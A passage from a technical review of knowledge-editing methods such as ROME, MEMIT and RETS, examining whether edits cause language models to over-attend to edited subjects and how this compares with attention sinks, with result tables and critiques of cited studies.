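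Wang and colleagues describe the edited model as neglecting the rest of the context, but their experiments don't show whether it errs because of this neglect or because it copies too much from "Tower". In the patching experiment, lowering the score for "Tower" reduces what the head copies from it and, through the softmax, gives weight back to all other tokens. Either change could improve the answer. Lowering the weight on "Tower" while keeping the other weights at their reduced values would separate the two effects. The distinction matters for reasoning because a model that neglects the question might skip steps that the question requires, whereas a model that copies too much might just insert "New York" into otherwise complete reasoning.

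### A penalty on heads that over-attend

The extra attention may come from ROME's loss function. When ROME searches for v*, any vector that makes "New York" more probable lowers the loss. A vector can do this by carrying the right content or by producing attention keys that match the queries of later heads. The loss does not penalize the second method. The only prompt it includes that mentions the Eiffel Tower but where "New York" would be wrong is the neutral "The Eiffel Tower is a".

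Wang and colleagues therefore add a term that makes over-attention costly. For each layer, they find the largest attention weight that any head of the unedited model gives to the subject's last token from the end of the prompt. While the software adjusts z, it selects every head in that layer whose weight on the subject exceeds this maximum. It then minimises

total loss(z) = loss(z) + γ × sum of KL(original weights ‖ weights with z) over the selected heads

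Here γ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence compares all of a head's weights at the last position, so the penalty grows as the head moves away from its original pattern.

If a layer has three heads that originally give the subject weights of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, and a trial vector raises these to 0.25, 0.20 and 0.45, only the third head is penalised, because only its weight exceeds the limit of 0.30. The first head is not penalised, although its weight has increased fivefold. Penalising only the selected heads still worked better than penalising all heads, for both edit success and side effects.

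The table shows the scores without and with the penalty. Brackets give the unedited model's score.

| Model and method | Relation | Distracting neighbour | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME | 11.94 → 27.75 (79.73) | 30.42 → 49.35 (61.99) | 99.58 → 96.36 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 25.78 → 34.68 (79.73) | 38.00 → 47.35 (61.99) | 95.47 → 93.21 |
| GPT-J, PMET | 27.68 → 33.33 (79.73) | 39.79 → 47.47 (61.99) | 92.67 → 89.09 |
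| Llama3 8B, ROME | 29.38 → 47.67 (92.66) | 52.21 → 58.51 (64.25) | 99.52 → 96.90 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B, ROME | 15.11 → 34.89 (83.76) | 8.84 → 34.95 (58.34) | 98.75 → 96.13 |

With ROME in GPT-J, the penalty recovers 60% of the loss on the distracting-neighbour test but only 23% of the loss on the relation test. With ROME in the two larger models, it recovers about 53% on the first test and 29% on the second.

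The loss is larger than the paraphrase scores indicate, because they count a success whenever the new answer ("New York") is more probable than the old one. In GPT-J, the share of successes fell by only about three points, but the average probability of the new answer on paraphrased prompts fell from 76.9% to 53.7%.

In GPT-J, Wang and colleagues ran ROME for 20 optimisation steps without the penalty and 80 with it, so the penalty was not the only difference between the two versions. The extra steps are unlikely to explain the gains, because changing the number of steps in ordinary ROME gave a worse balance between successful edits and side effects.

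They also tested two methods that work differently from ROME. WISE stores edits in a side memory, and MEND uses a separately trained network to compute the change in weights. Adding an attention penalty raised the relation score from 25.24 to 36.44 with WISE and from 24.46 to 39.73 with MEND. Over-attention may therefore occur with several editing methods, although both methods still scored below 13 on the distracting-neighbour test.

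### Damage that remains

The patching experiment shows that over-attention causes many of the wrong answers, but most of the relation failure remains even with the penalty. In a sample of 500 facts, increasing the penalty's strength γ eightfold, from 0.005 to 0.04, raised the relation score only from 33.83 to 34.13.

Some over-attention may have remained despite the penalty. The software applies the penalty only to prompts that express the edited fact, such as "Eiffel Tower is located in", and not to prompts about the tower's colour. Heads can also attend more to the subject than before without being penalized, as long as they stay below the limit. Wang and colleagues did not report how much attention the subject still received on the relation test, so over-attention could still explain part of the remaining failure.

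The content at the subject's position is another likely cause. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an edit may erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject. This would hurt the relation test more than the distracting-neighbour test. A model can answer a question about the Louvre by attending less to the Eiffel Tower, but it needs the tower's own vector to answer a question about the tower's colour. If that vector now mainly encodes "New York", the model won't recover the colour even with a normal attention weight.

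*Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the relation failure to the position of the edit. ROME changes the vector at the subject's last token, so "New York" is added to the residual stream before the model has processed the words that specify a location or a colour. On this account, an edit could affect other relations even if every head kept its original attention weights.

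Their own method, RETS, edits an MLP layer at the last token of the relation, where the model has processed both the subject and the relation. An edit there can easily affect other subjects with the same relation, so RETS adds a constraint that keeps the outputs for those subjects close to their original values. The table compares RETS with ROME in GPT-J.

| Method | Relation | Neighbour | Paraphrase |
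|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 48.5 | 79.4 | 99.0 |
| RETS | 83.3 | 65.5 | 74.2 |
| RETS without the constraint | 90.7 | 23.7 | 82.0 |

Liu and colleagues built their relation test from answers that the unedited model already preferred, so the unedited model scores 100 by construction. ROME's score of 48.5 on this test is therefore not comparable with its 11.94 on Wang and colleagues' test. In one example, Liu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese. The ROME edit also changed his club to Shanghai Shenhua in the model's output, while the RETS edit left it as FC Barcelona.

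Moving the edit helps with other relations but harms performance on neighbours and paraphrases, so the edit's position seems to affect which errors occur rather than whether any do. The result also doesn't rule out over-attention. Liu and colleagues did not measure attention to the subject after their edits, and a change at the relation's last token does not alter the subject's vector. RETS could therefore work partly because it does not cause later heads to attend more to the subject.

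Other findings fit the idea that the subject's vector carries too much of an edit. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) reports that several edits to the same subject interfere with each other, and attributes this to the editing methods' heavy reliance on subject information. Attention can also counteract an edit. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that certain heads in later layers carry information about the original fact to the last position, which helps explain why some prompts make an edited model return to its old answer.

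There is therefore good evidence that over-attention causes specificity failure, but calling it a side effect implies that an edit could work without it. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) objects that work on attention drift explains how edits fail but not what makes them succeed. Wang and colleagues' own results give this objection some support, because many facts became hard to edit when they kept the search for v* from optimising attention weights.

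## The view that over-attention is what makes an edit work

Over-attention may contribute to both an edit's success and its side effects. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues argue that an edit leaves the old fact in the model and succeeds by making later layers attend disproportionately to the new one.

Models can often recall a fact by several routes, and when researchers disable one layer, later layers partly compensate. ROME changes only one layer, yet the edited model almost always gives the new answer. To explain this, Holmov and colleagues propose that the edit overwhelms the other routes instead of rewriting them. If so, every successful edit involves over-attention, and preventing over-attention would also stop the edit from working. Their evidence comes from short prompts, so it concerns how an edit changes an answer, not when a model ends its written reasoning.

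### One mask for thousands of edits

If all edits use the same mechanism, they may depend on the same few weights. To find such weights, Holmov and colleagues trained a mask K, a matrix of zeros and ones with the same shape as the edited matrix Ŵ. They multiply the two entry by entry, which sets a weight to zero wherever the mask has a zero:

masked weights = Ŵ ⊙ K

The ROME experiment used 3,000 separate edits to CounterFact facts from ten relations. During training, the software loaded the weights of one edited model after another, applied the same mask to each, and updated only the mask. Gradient descent can't adjust zeros and ones directly, so the mask held numbers between 0 and 1 until a threshold made it binary at the end.

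The loss has three parts. One compares the masked model's probabilities for the old answer, o, and the new answer, o*:

R = −[log P(o) − log P(o*)]

R is negative when the old answer is ahead. Another part, S, is the share of weights that the mask removes. The last is the KL divergence between the predictions of the masked model and those of the unedited model. Together they give

loss = β × KL + max(0, S − 0.10) + max(0, R + 3)

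with β = 3.26. The final term vanishes only when R is −3 or lower, which means that the old answer is at least 20 times as probable as the new one. If it is only twice as probable, R is −0.69 and the term adds 2.31. The limit on S is much softer, since a mask that removes 15% of the weights adds only 0.05.

Holmov and colleagues then applied the ROME masks to 1,700 other edits from the same ten relations. For MEMIT, they inserted 1,000 facts at once for training and another 1,000 for testing, and masked only the last edited layer. In the table, an edit counts as reversed if the old answer is more probable than the new one. Without a mask, at most 1.7% of ROME edits and 7.2% of MEMIT edits were reversed. "Same top answer" is the share of test edits for which the masked and unedited models rank the same token first.

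| Method and model | Weights removed | Reversed, training | Reversed, test | Same top answer, test | Perplexity: unedited → edited → masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% | 17.8 → 44.5 → 25.7 |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% | 9.5 → 9.6 → 10.1 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% | 7.4 → 8.1 → 7.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% | 17.8 → 17.9 → 19.0 |
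| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% | 9.5 → 10.8 → 12.5 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% | 7.4 → 7.7 → 7.7 |

A single mask reverses most edits that it was not trained on. For ROME in Qwen2.5, the mask reversed 68% of unseen edits, which is below the abstract's figure of over 70%, even though it removed more weights than any other mask.

The training and test facts use the same relations, and the 1,700 test facts have only 204 different old answers. A mask could therefore do well partly by favouring common correct answers. To check whether the masks depend on particular relations, Holmov and colleagues tested them on 1,000 ROME edits from ten other relations. The masks reversed 77% of the edits in GPT-2 XL, almost as high a share as before, but only 59% in LLaMA-3.2.

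### Larger contributions from later attention layers

Holmov and colleagues examined what the edits and the mask change inside the model by using the logit lens to split an answer's score into each layer's contribution. In the unedited GPT-2 XL, the MLP that ROME later edits contributes 0.13 to the score of the old answer. After the edit, it contributes 4.55 to the score of the new answer, 35 times as much. The attention layers that follow also contribute far more than usual.

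In LLaMA-3.2, the signal at the edited layer grows modestly, and the attention contributions rise sharply much later, in layers 19 to 21. In both models, the MLPs after the edited layer contribute roughly similar amounts to old and new answers. MEMIT makes smaller changes to each layer it edits, but attention contributions also rise in later layers.

The mask undoes most of this. In GPT-2 XL, it removes the jump at the edited layer and greatly reduces the later attention contributions. In LLaMA-3.2, it removes the rise in layers 19 to 21. It also removes a rise in MLP contributions in layers 20 to 22, which was probably a response to what attention had added.

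An edit can replace the old answer without suppressing it, by raising the new answer's score above the old one's. Suppose the old answer has a score of 8 and the new one a score of 4, which makes the old answer 55 times as probable. If the edit raises the new answer's score to 12 and leaves the old one's at 8, the new answer becomes 55 times as probable. Holmov and colleagues describe the old fact as suppressed, but some of their own measurements fit this explanation better. In GPT-2 XL, the layers that MEMIT modifies contribute more to the old answer's score after the edit than before it.

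The LLaMA-3.2 results are also harder to interpret. After ROME edits, the new answer has an average probability of 87% in GPT-2 XL but only 0.02% in LLaMA-3.2. Wang and colleagues report 98% for ROME in the larger Llama3 8B. The LLaMA-3.2 figure may be low because the software measured a form of the answer that the model rarely writes, such as the word without the space before it. If the logit lens analysis used the same tokens, it does little to explain why LLaMA-3.2 gives the new answer.

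### The same contribution from different attention weights

Holmov and colleagues use "overattention" for a rise in attention contributions, whereas Wang and colleagues measured attention weights. If a head copies different content, its contribution can rise while its attention weight stays the same.

In an invented example, an attention head at the end of the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in" affects the score of "New York" only through what it copies from "Tower".

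| Case | Weight on "Tower" | Effect on "New York" at a weight of 1 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Edit changes the content only | 0.10 | 30 | 3 |
| Edit changes content and weight | 0.60 | 5 | 3 |
| Edit changes the weight only, to its maximum | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

Two of these edits raise the contribution to 3, thirty times its original value. By Holmov and colleagues' measure, the head over-attends equally in both cases, but by Wang and colleagues' measure it over-attends only when its weight on "Tower" rises to 0.60. The last row shows that extra weight alone could not produce so large an increase here, because a weight can't exceed 1.

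The difference matters for reasoning because a head that gives less attention to the rest of the text may miss a requirement in the question. When the weight rises to 0.60, the rest of the text keeps only 0.40 of the head's attention. When only the content changes, the rest keeps 0.90, so a model could show a large rise in attention contributions without neglecting any part of the question.

Some rise in attention contributions is also unavoidable. ROME changes the vector at "Tower", and only attention can carry that change to the end of the prompt. Almost any successful edit at the subject's position must therefore increase what attention contributes to the new answer, even if every head's attention weights stay the same. Almost any intervention that reverses such an edit must likewise reduce this contribution. The logit lens results show that the edit's effect passes through attention,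 but not that the heads attend to the subject more than before.

A fair test would also compare edited facts with unedited facts whose answers are equally probable. GPT-2 XL gives the old answers an average probability of only 4.5% before editing, and gives the new answers 87% after editing. Much more probable answers can be expected to receive larger contributions, whether they come from an edit or from training.

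### How an edited answer develops from layer to layer

In *STEAM*, Jeong, Sun and colleagues (2025) chose a better comparison. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to London, they collected other facts whose answer is London, such as the city the River Thames flows through, and kept those the model already completed correctly. They then used the logit lens to track the answer's probability at the last position of each prompt.

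For facts learned in training, the average probability rose gradually from layer to layer. For edited facts, it rose sharply in the middle layers and soon levelled off. Jeong and colleagues interpret this as a shortcut that activates the new answer directly and bypasses the model's usual way of recalling facts. In their plots of individual examples, from the middle layers onwards, the hidden states for edited facts also follow a separate path.

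This fits Holmov and colleagues' finding that edits produce an unusually strong signal. But the gradual average could hide sudden rises in single facts. If the probability jumps at layer 12 for one fact, layer 16 for another and layer 20 for a third, the average climbs in steps, and with many facts it looks smooth. ROME makes all its edits in the same layer, so their jumps are more likely to happen at the same point. ROME also optimises the new answer's probability until it is very high, whereas the answers to the comparison facts only had to be the model's first choice.

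To bring edited facts closer to ordinary ones, Jeong and colleagues average the hidden states of the comparison facts at each layer and call the result a semantic anchor. They then add a term to ROME's loss:

new loss = old loss + 5 × average of (1 − cosine similarity to the anchor) over layers 13 to 17

In GPT-J, the new answer still ranked above the old one after every edit. The score on questions that combine the edited fact with another fact rose from 32.4 to 37.0 in GPT-J, from 45.4 to 47.4 in Qwen2 7B, and from 42.8 to 45.9 in Llama3 8B. An edit can therefore succeed through a less separate path, and the model can then use the new fact slightly better. Jeong and colleagues did not measure attention weights, so it remains open whether the shortcut involves over-attention.

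### What setting weights to zero can show

The mask's success on unseen edits suggests that different edits have something in common. It is less certain that they depend on the weights the mask removes, because the mask deletes the whole weight at a position and not just the change that ROME made there. If an edit raises a weight from 0.40 to 0.42, masking it removes the original 0.40 as well as the added 0.02. In general:

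masked weights = edited weights − original weights at masked positions − update at masked positions

All the edits start from the same model, so the original weights at the masked positions are the same. A given mask therefore makes the same large change to the layer each time, plus a smaller one that varies with the edit. The large change might be enough to counteract many edits, even if they changed different weights.

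The mask probably works mainly by deleting original weights, since it appears to leave nearly all of the update in place. In GPT-2 XL, the average size of the update is 18.47 over the whole matrix and 1.85 over the masked positions. If these are Euclidean norms, as the notation suggests, the masked positions contain 10% of the weights but only about 1% of the update's squared size. In LLaMA-3.2, the corresponding sizes are 3.91 and 0.57, which puts about 2% of the squared size in the masked positions.

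Holmov and colleagues also compared simpler ways of choosing weights, each time either setting the chosen weights to zero or restoring their values from before the edit. When they chose the largest weights in the edited matrix, zeroing reversed far more edits than restoring did, so much of zeroing's effect must come from deleting the original weights. They do not report the results of restoring the weights chosen by the trained mask, which would directly separate the effect of deleting original weights from the effect of undoing the edit.

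In the same comparison, zeroing the 30% of weights with the largest updates reversed over 90% of edits. Removing whole rows or columns reversed as many only when 90% to 100% of the matrix was deleted. The old answer can evidently become the model's top answer again even when almost nothing of the edited matrix is left, so other parts of the model must support it. This is good evidence that ROME does not erase the old fact, but the results can be explained without a mechanism that all edits share.

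The edits may simply share an oversized output at the edited layer, which the mask reduces. This would also explain why the mask repairs other damage. For example, one ROME edit raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity to almost 22 million, and the mask brought it down to 55. An oversized output could cause over-attention, but its content alone could also increase attention contributions.

In a further experiment, Holmov and colleagues kept the mask active while making new edits with ROME. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%, with similar drops for every relation. They conclude that the masked weights are necessary and that ROME can't compensate when they are masked.

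The fall is large, but 38% of the edits still succeeded, so the weights are not strictly necessary. ROME is poorly suited to compensating for blocked weights because it computes the change to the matrix in a single step, from a formula that assumes all the weights remain active. A method that adjusted the remaining weights by gradient descent might do better. Holmov and colleagues also do not compare their mask with a random one of the same size, so part of the fall may come simply from disabling a tenth of the layer.

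### Old facts that return after an edit

Prompts alone can also bring an old fact back. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues give the example of a model edited to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as president. It completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but goes back to Biden if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first. They call such an edit superficial.

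They tested three kinds of text placed before the prompt: a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question like the one about Biden. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Llama3 8B then gave the old answer. AlphaEdit is a later method that restricts its updates to protect other stored facts.

| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repeated answer | Question |
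|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

Xie and colleagues selected the test cases because the old answer returned after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or another method, MEND, so these failure rates don't apply to edits in general.

The added text affects the model in two places. At the subject's last token, it weakens the new answer in the earlier layers, though the old answer does not overtake it there. With ROME, this may happen because the added text changes the key at that token, so that it matches the key used for the edit less closely and the matrix returns less of the new value. In later layers, certain attention heads write the old answer into the residual stream at the end of the prompt. Switching off these heads in ROME-edited Llama3 lowered the old answer's average probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised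 the new answer's from 16.5% to 20.7%.

The results are compatible with the claim that the old fact survives, but the heads could instead be copying the old answer from the prompt, since all three kinds of text mention it. Xie and colleagues also decomposed the heads' output matrices and found components that encode the old answer, but how active each component is depends on the head's input, and therefore on the prompt. Naming a third person in the added text would help separate the explanations. If the model then named that person as president as often as it now gives the old answer, copying would be enough to explain the effect.

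In these cases, attention carries the old answer to the end of the prompt, not the new one. Attention is therefore how either answer can become the model's output, so a large contribution from attention is not unique to edits.

### Edits made without optimising attention

A more direct test is to prevent the search for the new value from exploiting attention. Wang and colleagues did this for 100 ROME edits in GPT-2 XL by blocking the gradients that pass through the attention weights. The search could then improve only what later heads copy, though the attention weights could still change as a by-product.

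The new answer's probability was very high after some edits and very low after others. Under ordinary ROME, it had averaged more than 95%. Wang and colleagues called a fact easy to edit if the new answer's probability stayed above 95% with the gradients blocked, and hard if it did not. The two groups were about the same size. The table gives pass rates on the tests described in the previous section.

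| Facts | Editing | New fact | Paraphrase | Distracting neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | None | 18.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 |
| Easy | ROME | 100.0 | 100.0 | 16.0 |
| Easy | ROME, gradients blocked | 100.0 | 91.0 | 40.3 |
| Hard | None | 14.3 | 13.6 | 54.5 |
| Hard | ROME | 98.4 | 90.9 | 9.0 |
| Hard | ROME, gradients blocked | 71.4 | 77.2 | 37.7 |

The 100% for easy facts follows from how the groups were defined. For hard facts, the new answer often remained improbable, but it was still more probable than the old one in 71.4% of cases. The combined figure is about 86%. Optimising attention therefore strengthens many edits, but most can make the new answer more probable than the old one without it.

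Ordinary ROME had also changed the attention weights most for the hard facts. A fact's difficulty, measured as 1 minus the new answer's probability with the gradients blocked, had a correlation of 0.75 with attention drift. This suggests that ROME relies on extra attention where changing the content is not enough.

For the easy facts, over-attention looks like a side effect, because the edit works equally well on its own prompt when the gradients are blocked, and the neighbour score recovers from 16.0 to 40.3. For the hard facts, blocking the gradients also improves the neighbour score but weakens the edit, so over-attention seems to produce both the success and the damage. Both views can therefore hold, for different facts and to different degrees. These results come from only 100 edits on one model, so the shares of easy and hard facts may differ in other models.

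Results with the attention penalty from the previous section are also evidence against the stronger claim that edits can't work without over-attention. After ROME edits, GPT-J assigned the new answer an average probability of 99.3% with the penalty and 99.4% without it, even though the penalty applies to the prompts that express the edited fact. But the penalty permits some extra attention, so this result is not conclusive.

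Restoring the original attention weights on the prompt that expresses the edited fact would settle whether the edit depends on over-attention. Wang and colleagues restored them only on prompts where the new answer was wrong. If an edited model still completed "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "New York" when every head had its original weights, the new content alone would be enough to produce the edited answer. If it went back to "Paris", the edit would depend on extra attention to "Eiffel Tower".

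## Whether an over-attended entity is an attention sink

An edited entity and an attention sink both get more attention than their meaning seems to justify. If the edited entity is a sink, most of its extra attention may be attention the model did not need elsewhere, so there is little reason to expect damage to reasoning. Otherwise, findings about sinks, such as their short value vectors, do not apply to edits.

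An entity can stand anywhere in a text, so the comparison makes sense only if sinks can form away from the first token.

### Sinks that form in the middle layers

In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found attention sinks they call secondary sinks in long reasoning traces on competition mathematics problems. In the 14-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model, tokens at positions such as 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 behaved like any others up to layer 22. After that, their residual stream vectors became orders of magnitude longer than average, while their key and value vectors became shorter than average, as with the first token. Primary sinks appear in the same early layer as the first token's sink and last through the rest of the network, whereas secondary sinks last for 2 to 22 layers.

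Most secondary sinks are tokens with little meaning of their own. In Qwen3-14B, line breaks and spaces each made up about 20% of them, the digit 1 made up 14% and the digit 0 made up 10%. Digits can matter in a mathematics problem, so some of these tokens may be informative. Names are not among the most frequent secondary sinks, but mathematical reasoning contains few names.

Wong and colleagues measure how much attention a token draws by averaging its attention weight over all later positions and all heads. Secondary sinks draw less attention than the first token. They appear at about the depth where attention to the first token is lowest, so they may compensate for that drop in attention, but the matching depth alone doesn't establish this.

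An MLP layer creates the sink. In the 14B model, the vectors that enter the MLP at layer 22 have little in common with the first token's direction, but the vectors that leave are almost parallel to it. Tokens with longer output vectors draw more attention and remain sinks for more layers. Earlier layers prepare the change, since the tokens that will become sinks already form a separate cluster by layer 19. Replacing their vectors with an average token's vector in earlier layers often prevented the sink, and later replacements worked better.

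Wong and colleagues then ran the same 30 traces through models from 11 families. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Layer where the primary sink forms | Secondary sinks | Most common layer of onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1 | None | – |
| R1, Llama 8B | 1 | None | – |
| Qwen2 7B | 3 | 7 | 17 |
| Qwen2-Math 7B | 4 | 68,709 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3 | 32 | 11 and 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 3 | 95,854 | 11 |
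| R1, Qwen 7B | 3 | 1,284 | 11 |
| R1, Qwen 14B | 4 | 75 | 22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6 | 134 | 16 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6 | 33,727 | 9 |

Secondary sinks are largely confined to Qwen models and R1 models distilled into Qwen. Wong and colleagues suggest that these sinks support reasoning, since they are so common in Qwen's mathematics versions. However, the mathematics versions also use a different base frequency in their position encoding, and the 7B R1 model has far fewer secondary sinks than Qwen2.5-Math. Wong and colleagues do not establish how these sinks affect the text a model writes.

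For this comparison, a token counted as a sink if its vector had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the first token's. This criterion would miss a token that draws heavy attention but whose vector points in a different direction, and an edited entity could be such a token.

### Repeated words that become sinks

When asked to repeat one word many times, some language models drift into unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the circuit that creates the first-token sink.

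The MLP neurons in this circuit respond to the first token because it can attend only to itself. Repeating a word many times can produce almost the same vector as a first token has. If a word occurs n times after k other tokens, and a head attends evenly to all of them, the other tokens get k/(k + n) of the attention. With ten other tokens, their share is 50% after ten repetitions and 1% after 1,000. The head's output is then close to what it would be if the word stood alone at the start of the text. Yona and colleagues prove that the vector at the last repetition converges to that of the single word as n grows.

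Setting the output of these neurons to zero shortened the vectors both at the first token and at the repeated words, so the two kinds of sink share a cause. A sink formed after about 450 repetitions in LLaMA-1 7B, 1,000 in LLaMA-2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama-3 8B. Some words, such as "dust", did not become sinks in LLaMA-2.

Yona and colleagues also held the responsible neuron at its ordinary value for every token except the first. In their examples, the model then kept repeating the word as instructed. Scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than two points in the three models tested. A sink in the wrong place can therefore damage a model's output. But repetition is unlikely to turn an edited entity into a sink, because a reasoning trace would rarely name an entity hundreds of times in a row.

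### What changes before a sink forms

An edit changes the residual stream before later heads compute their attention. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) tested whether such changes can affect a sink, but they tested only the sink at the first position and did not use edited models.

One study defines a sink as having formed at the first layer where at least half the heads give the first position an average weight above 0.3. To predict when this will happen, the study arranges the vectors of all tokens in a matrix and computes its singular values, which measure how the differences between tokens are spread over directions. It compares prompts only at the same layer of the same model, because sinks tend to form at a typical depth and a predictor could otherwise learn only the layer number.

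Adding the singular values to current attention gave better predictions than current attention alone. Average precision, which measures how well a predictor ranks the prompts about to form a sink above the rest, rose from 0.857 to 0.913 for sinks forming in the next layer. In the strictest comparison, it rose by 0.107 for sinks forming within two layers and by 0.053 within three, with no gain within four. The gain varies between sets of prompts, and on 372 new prompts for Qwen3 it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

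In a smaller Qwen3 test, the sink formed at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40, but extremely large activations appeared at layer 6 in both groups. For the 10 early prompts, heavy attention came before the large activations. A token can therefore meet this definition of a sink before its vector contains an extreme value, so an edited entity could be a sink even if its vector has an ordinary length.

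Yang and Song next altered the singular values after a layer computed its attention, leaving the average vector and the directions unchanged. They shifted the values towards or away from a pattern learned from the model's own states. Later sink strength differed between the two shifts by −0.008 in Qwen2.5, −0.015 in GLM-Z1 and +0.056 in GPT-OSS. Random changes of equal size rarely had such large effects.

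In these experiments, changing the residual stream strengthened a later sink in some models and weakened it in others. The experiments also changed the vectors of many tokens at once, whereas a ROME edit acts mainly at the subject. The results make it plausible that a ROME edit could affect a sink, but they don't predict whether the sink would get stronger or weaker.

### Edits to a subject that stands first

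The connection between attention sinks and model edits is clearest when the edited subject is the first token. *The Fall of ROME* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examines single ROME edits that ruin a whole model. In GPT-2 XL, the worst such edit raised perplexity from 69 to more than 26,000. In both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject of nearly all these edits was a single token at the start of the prompt.

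The cause is a discrepancy between ROME's formula and its code, which Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found independently. The formula uses one key, k*, throughout. This key is an average over texts in which other words precede the subject. The original code uses k* in only one factor and elsewhere uses k°, the key from the prompt with nothing in front of it:

coded update = (v* − Wk°)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk°)

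With a single key, the denominator would be (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*, which is positive for any nonzero key if C is invertible. It can be close to zero when two different keys are used. Normally k° resembles k*, so the discrepancy does little harm. But if the subject comes first, k° is the key of a first token, which differs sharply from the key of the same word later in a text.

In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that ruined the model and 9.60 for ordinary edits. The numerators differed much less, with average sizes of 169 and 80. Going by these averages, the harmful updates were roughly 500 times larger than the ordinary ones.

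In the earlier two-dimensional example, C is the identity matrix, k* is (1, 0), and another entity with the key (0.8, 0.6) receives 0.8 of the needed change. If k° is (0.01, 1), the denominator falls from 1 to 0.01, and the other entity receives 80 times the needed change. The edited prompt still receives exactly the right change, so a test of edit success alone would not reveal the effect on other entities.

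Yang and colleagues confirmed that position matters by putting random text in front of the problematic prompts, which made the subjects' keys look normal. Llama-2 usually avoids this failure because its tokenizer places a start marker before the subject. Without the marker, it also collapses on such prompts. A few other edits make Llama-2 collapse even with the marker, for unknown reasons.

Gupta and colleagues' later versions each use a single key throughout, k* in r-ROME and k° in p-ROME. The table shows their results for 5,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, made either separately or one after another in the same model.

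| Version | New fact, separate edits | Neighbour, separate edits | New fact, successive edits | Neighbour, successive edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 99.9 | 75.8 | 62.4 | 52.1 |
| r-ROME | 99.7 | 80.6 | 97.9 | 59.5 |
| p-ROME | 99.9 | 80.0 | 99.9 | 52.6 |

Using k* throughout prevents the collapse, but most of the problematic edits still fail. In tests by Yang and colleagues, only 5% succeeded in GPT-2 XL and 31% in GPT-J, because the test prompt still produces k°, which the new matrix does not map to v*. All of them succeeded when random text preceded the test prompt.

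Yang and colleagues suggest that the first token's key is unusual because that token can attend only to itself. The same restriction helps make the first token a sink, so the two effects probably share an origin. This shared origin is an inference, since neither study of the collapse measured attention. The subject in these cases is already in the first position, where the sink usually forms, before the edit, so these cases do not show that an edit creates a sink.

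### The edited entity compared with three kinds of sink

| Property | First-token sink | Secondary sink | Repeated word | Edited entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of its residual stream vector | Far above average | Far above average | Close to the first token's | No length reported, only correlations with errors |
| Layer of onset | Early, often layers 1 to 6 | Mostly middle layers | Layer 1 or 2 | No measurement of onset; the attention that causes errors is in middle and upper layers |
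| Length of its value vector | Far below average | Below average | No measurement | No measurement |
| Dependence on meaning | Slight | Mostly spaces, line breaks and digits | Some words do not become sinks | No direct measurement |
| Effect of removing the attention | Can severely damage a model trained with the sink | No measurement | No direct measurement; disabling the neuron restored repetition | No measurement of full removal; restoring the original weights reduces errors |

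Among secondary sinks, tokens with a longer MLP output vector draw more attention. For edited subjects, Wang and colleagues correlated vector length only with wrong answers, so their results don't show whether longer vectors attract more attention. The correlations were the same as those for the size of the edit. *One Mask to Rule Them All* reports a strong signal at the edited layer, but this doesn't answer the question either, because the signal measures support for the new answer, not vector length.

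The edited entity resembles a secondary sink most closely in how it starts to attract attention. In both cases, an MLP changes the vector at one token, and heads in later layers then attend to that token. However, ordinary recall involves similar steps, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the edited entity is a sink.

An over-attended entity probably differs from an attention sink mainly in what the attention heads copy from it. Restoring the original attention scores for the edited subject made wrong answers much less probable, so the extra attention must have had a substantial effect on the output. That effect could have come from the subject's value vectors or from the attention that other tokens lost, and measuring the value vectors would help to determine which.

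The first position remains an attention sink when its word is replaced, whereas a ROME edit usually does little damage unless the text names the edited subject. This suggests that over-attention, unlike a sink, depends on which entity the text names, but nobody has measured how attention changes when another name replaces the subject's.

Deleting the first token's keys and values can make a model incoherent, while reducing attention on an edited entity to its level before the edit improves the answers. But the deletion removes all attention to the token, and the reduction removes only the excess. A fairer comparison would block all attention to the edited entity, or reduce attention to the first token by a similar amount.

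An edited entity can still fit the loose definition of a sink. When the question is about the Louvre, the Eiffel Tower draws extra attention even though its meaning is of little use for predicting the correct answer. But this attention helps produce a wrong answer, so the edited entity does not merely absorb surplus attention.

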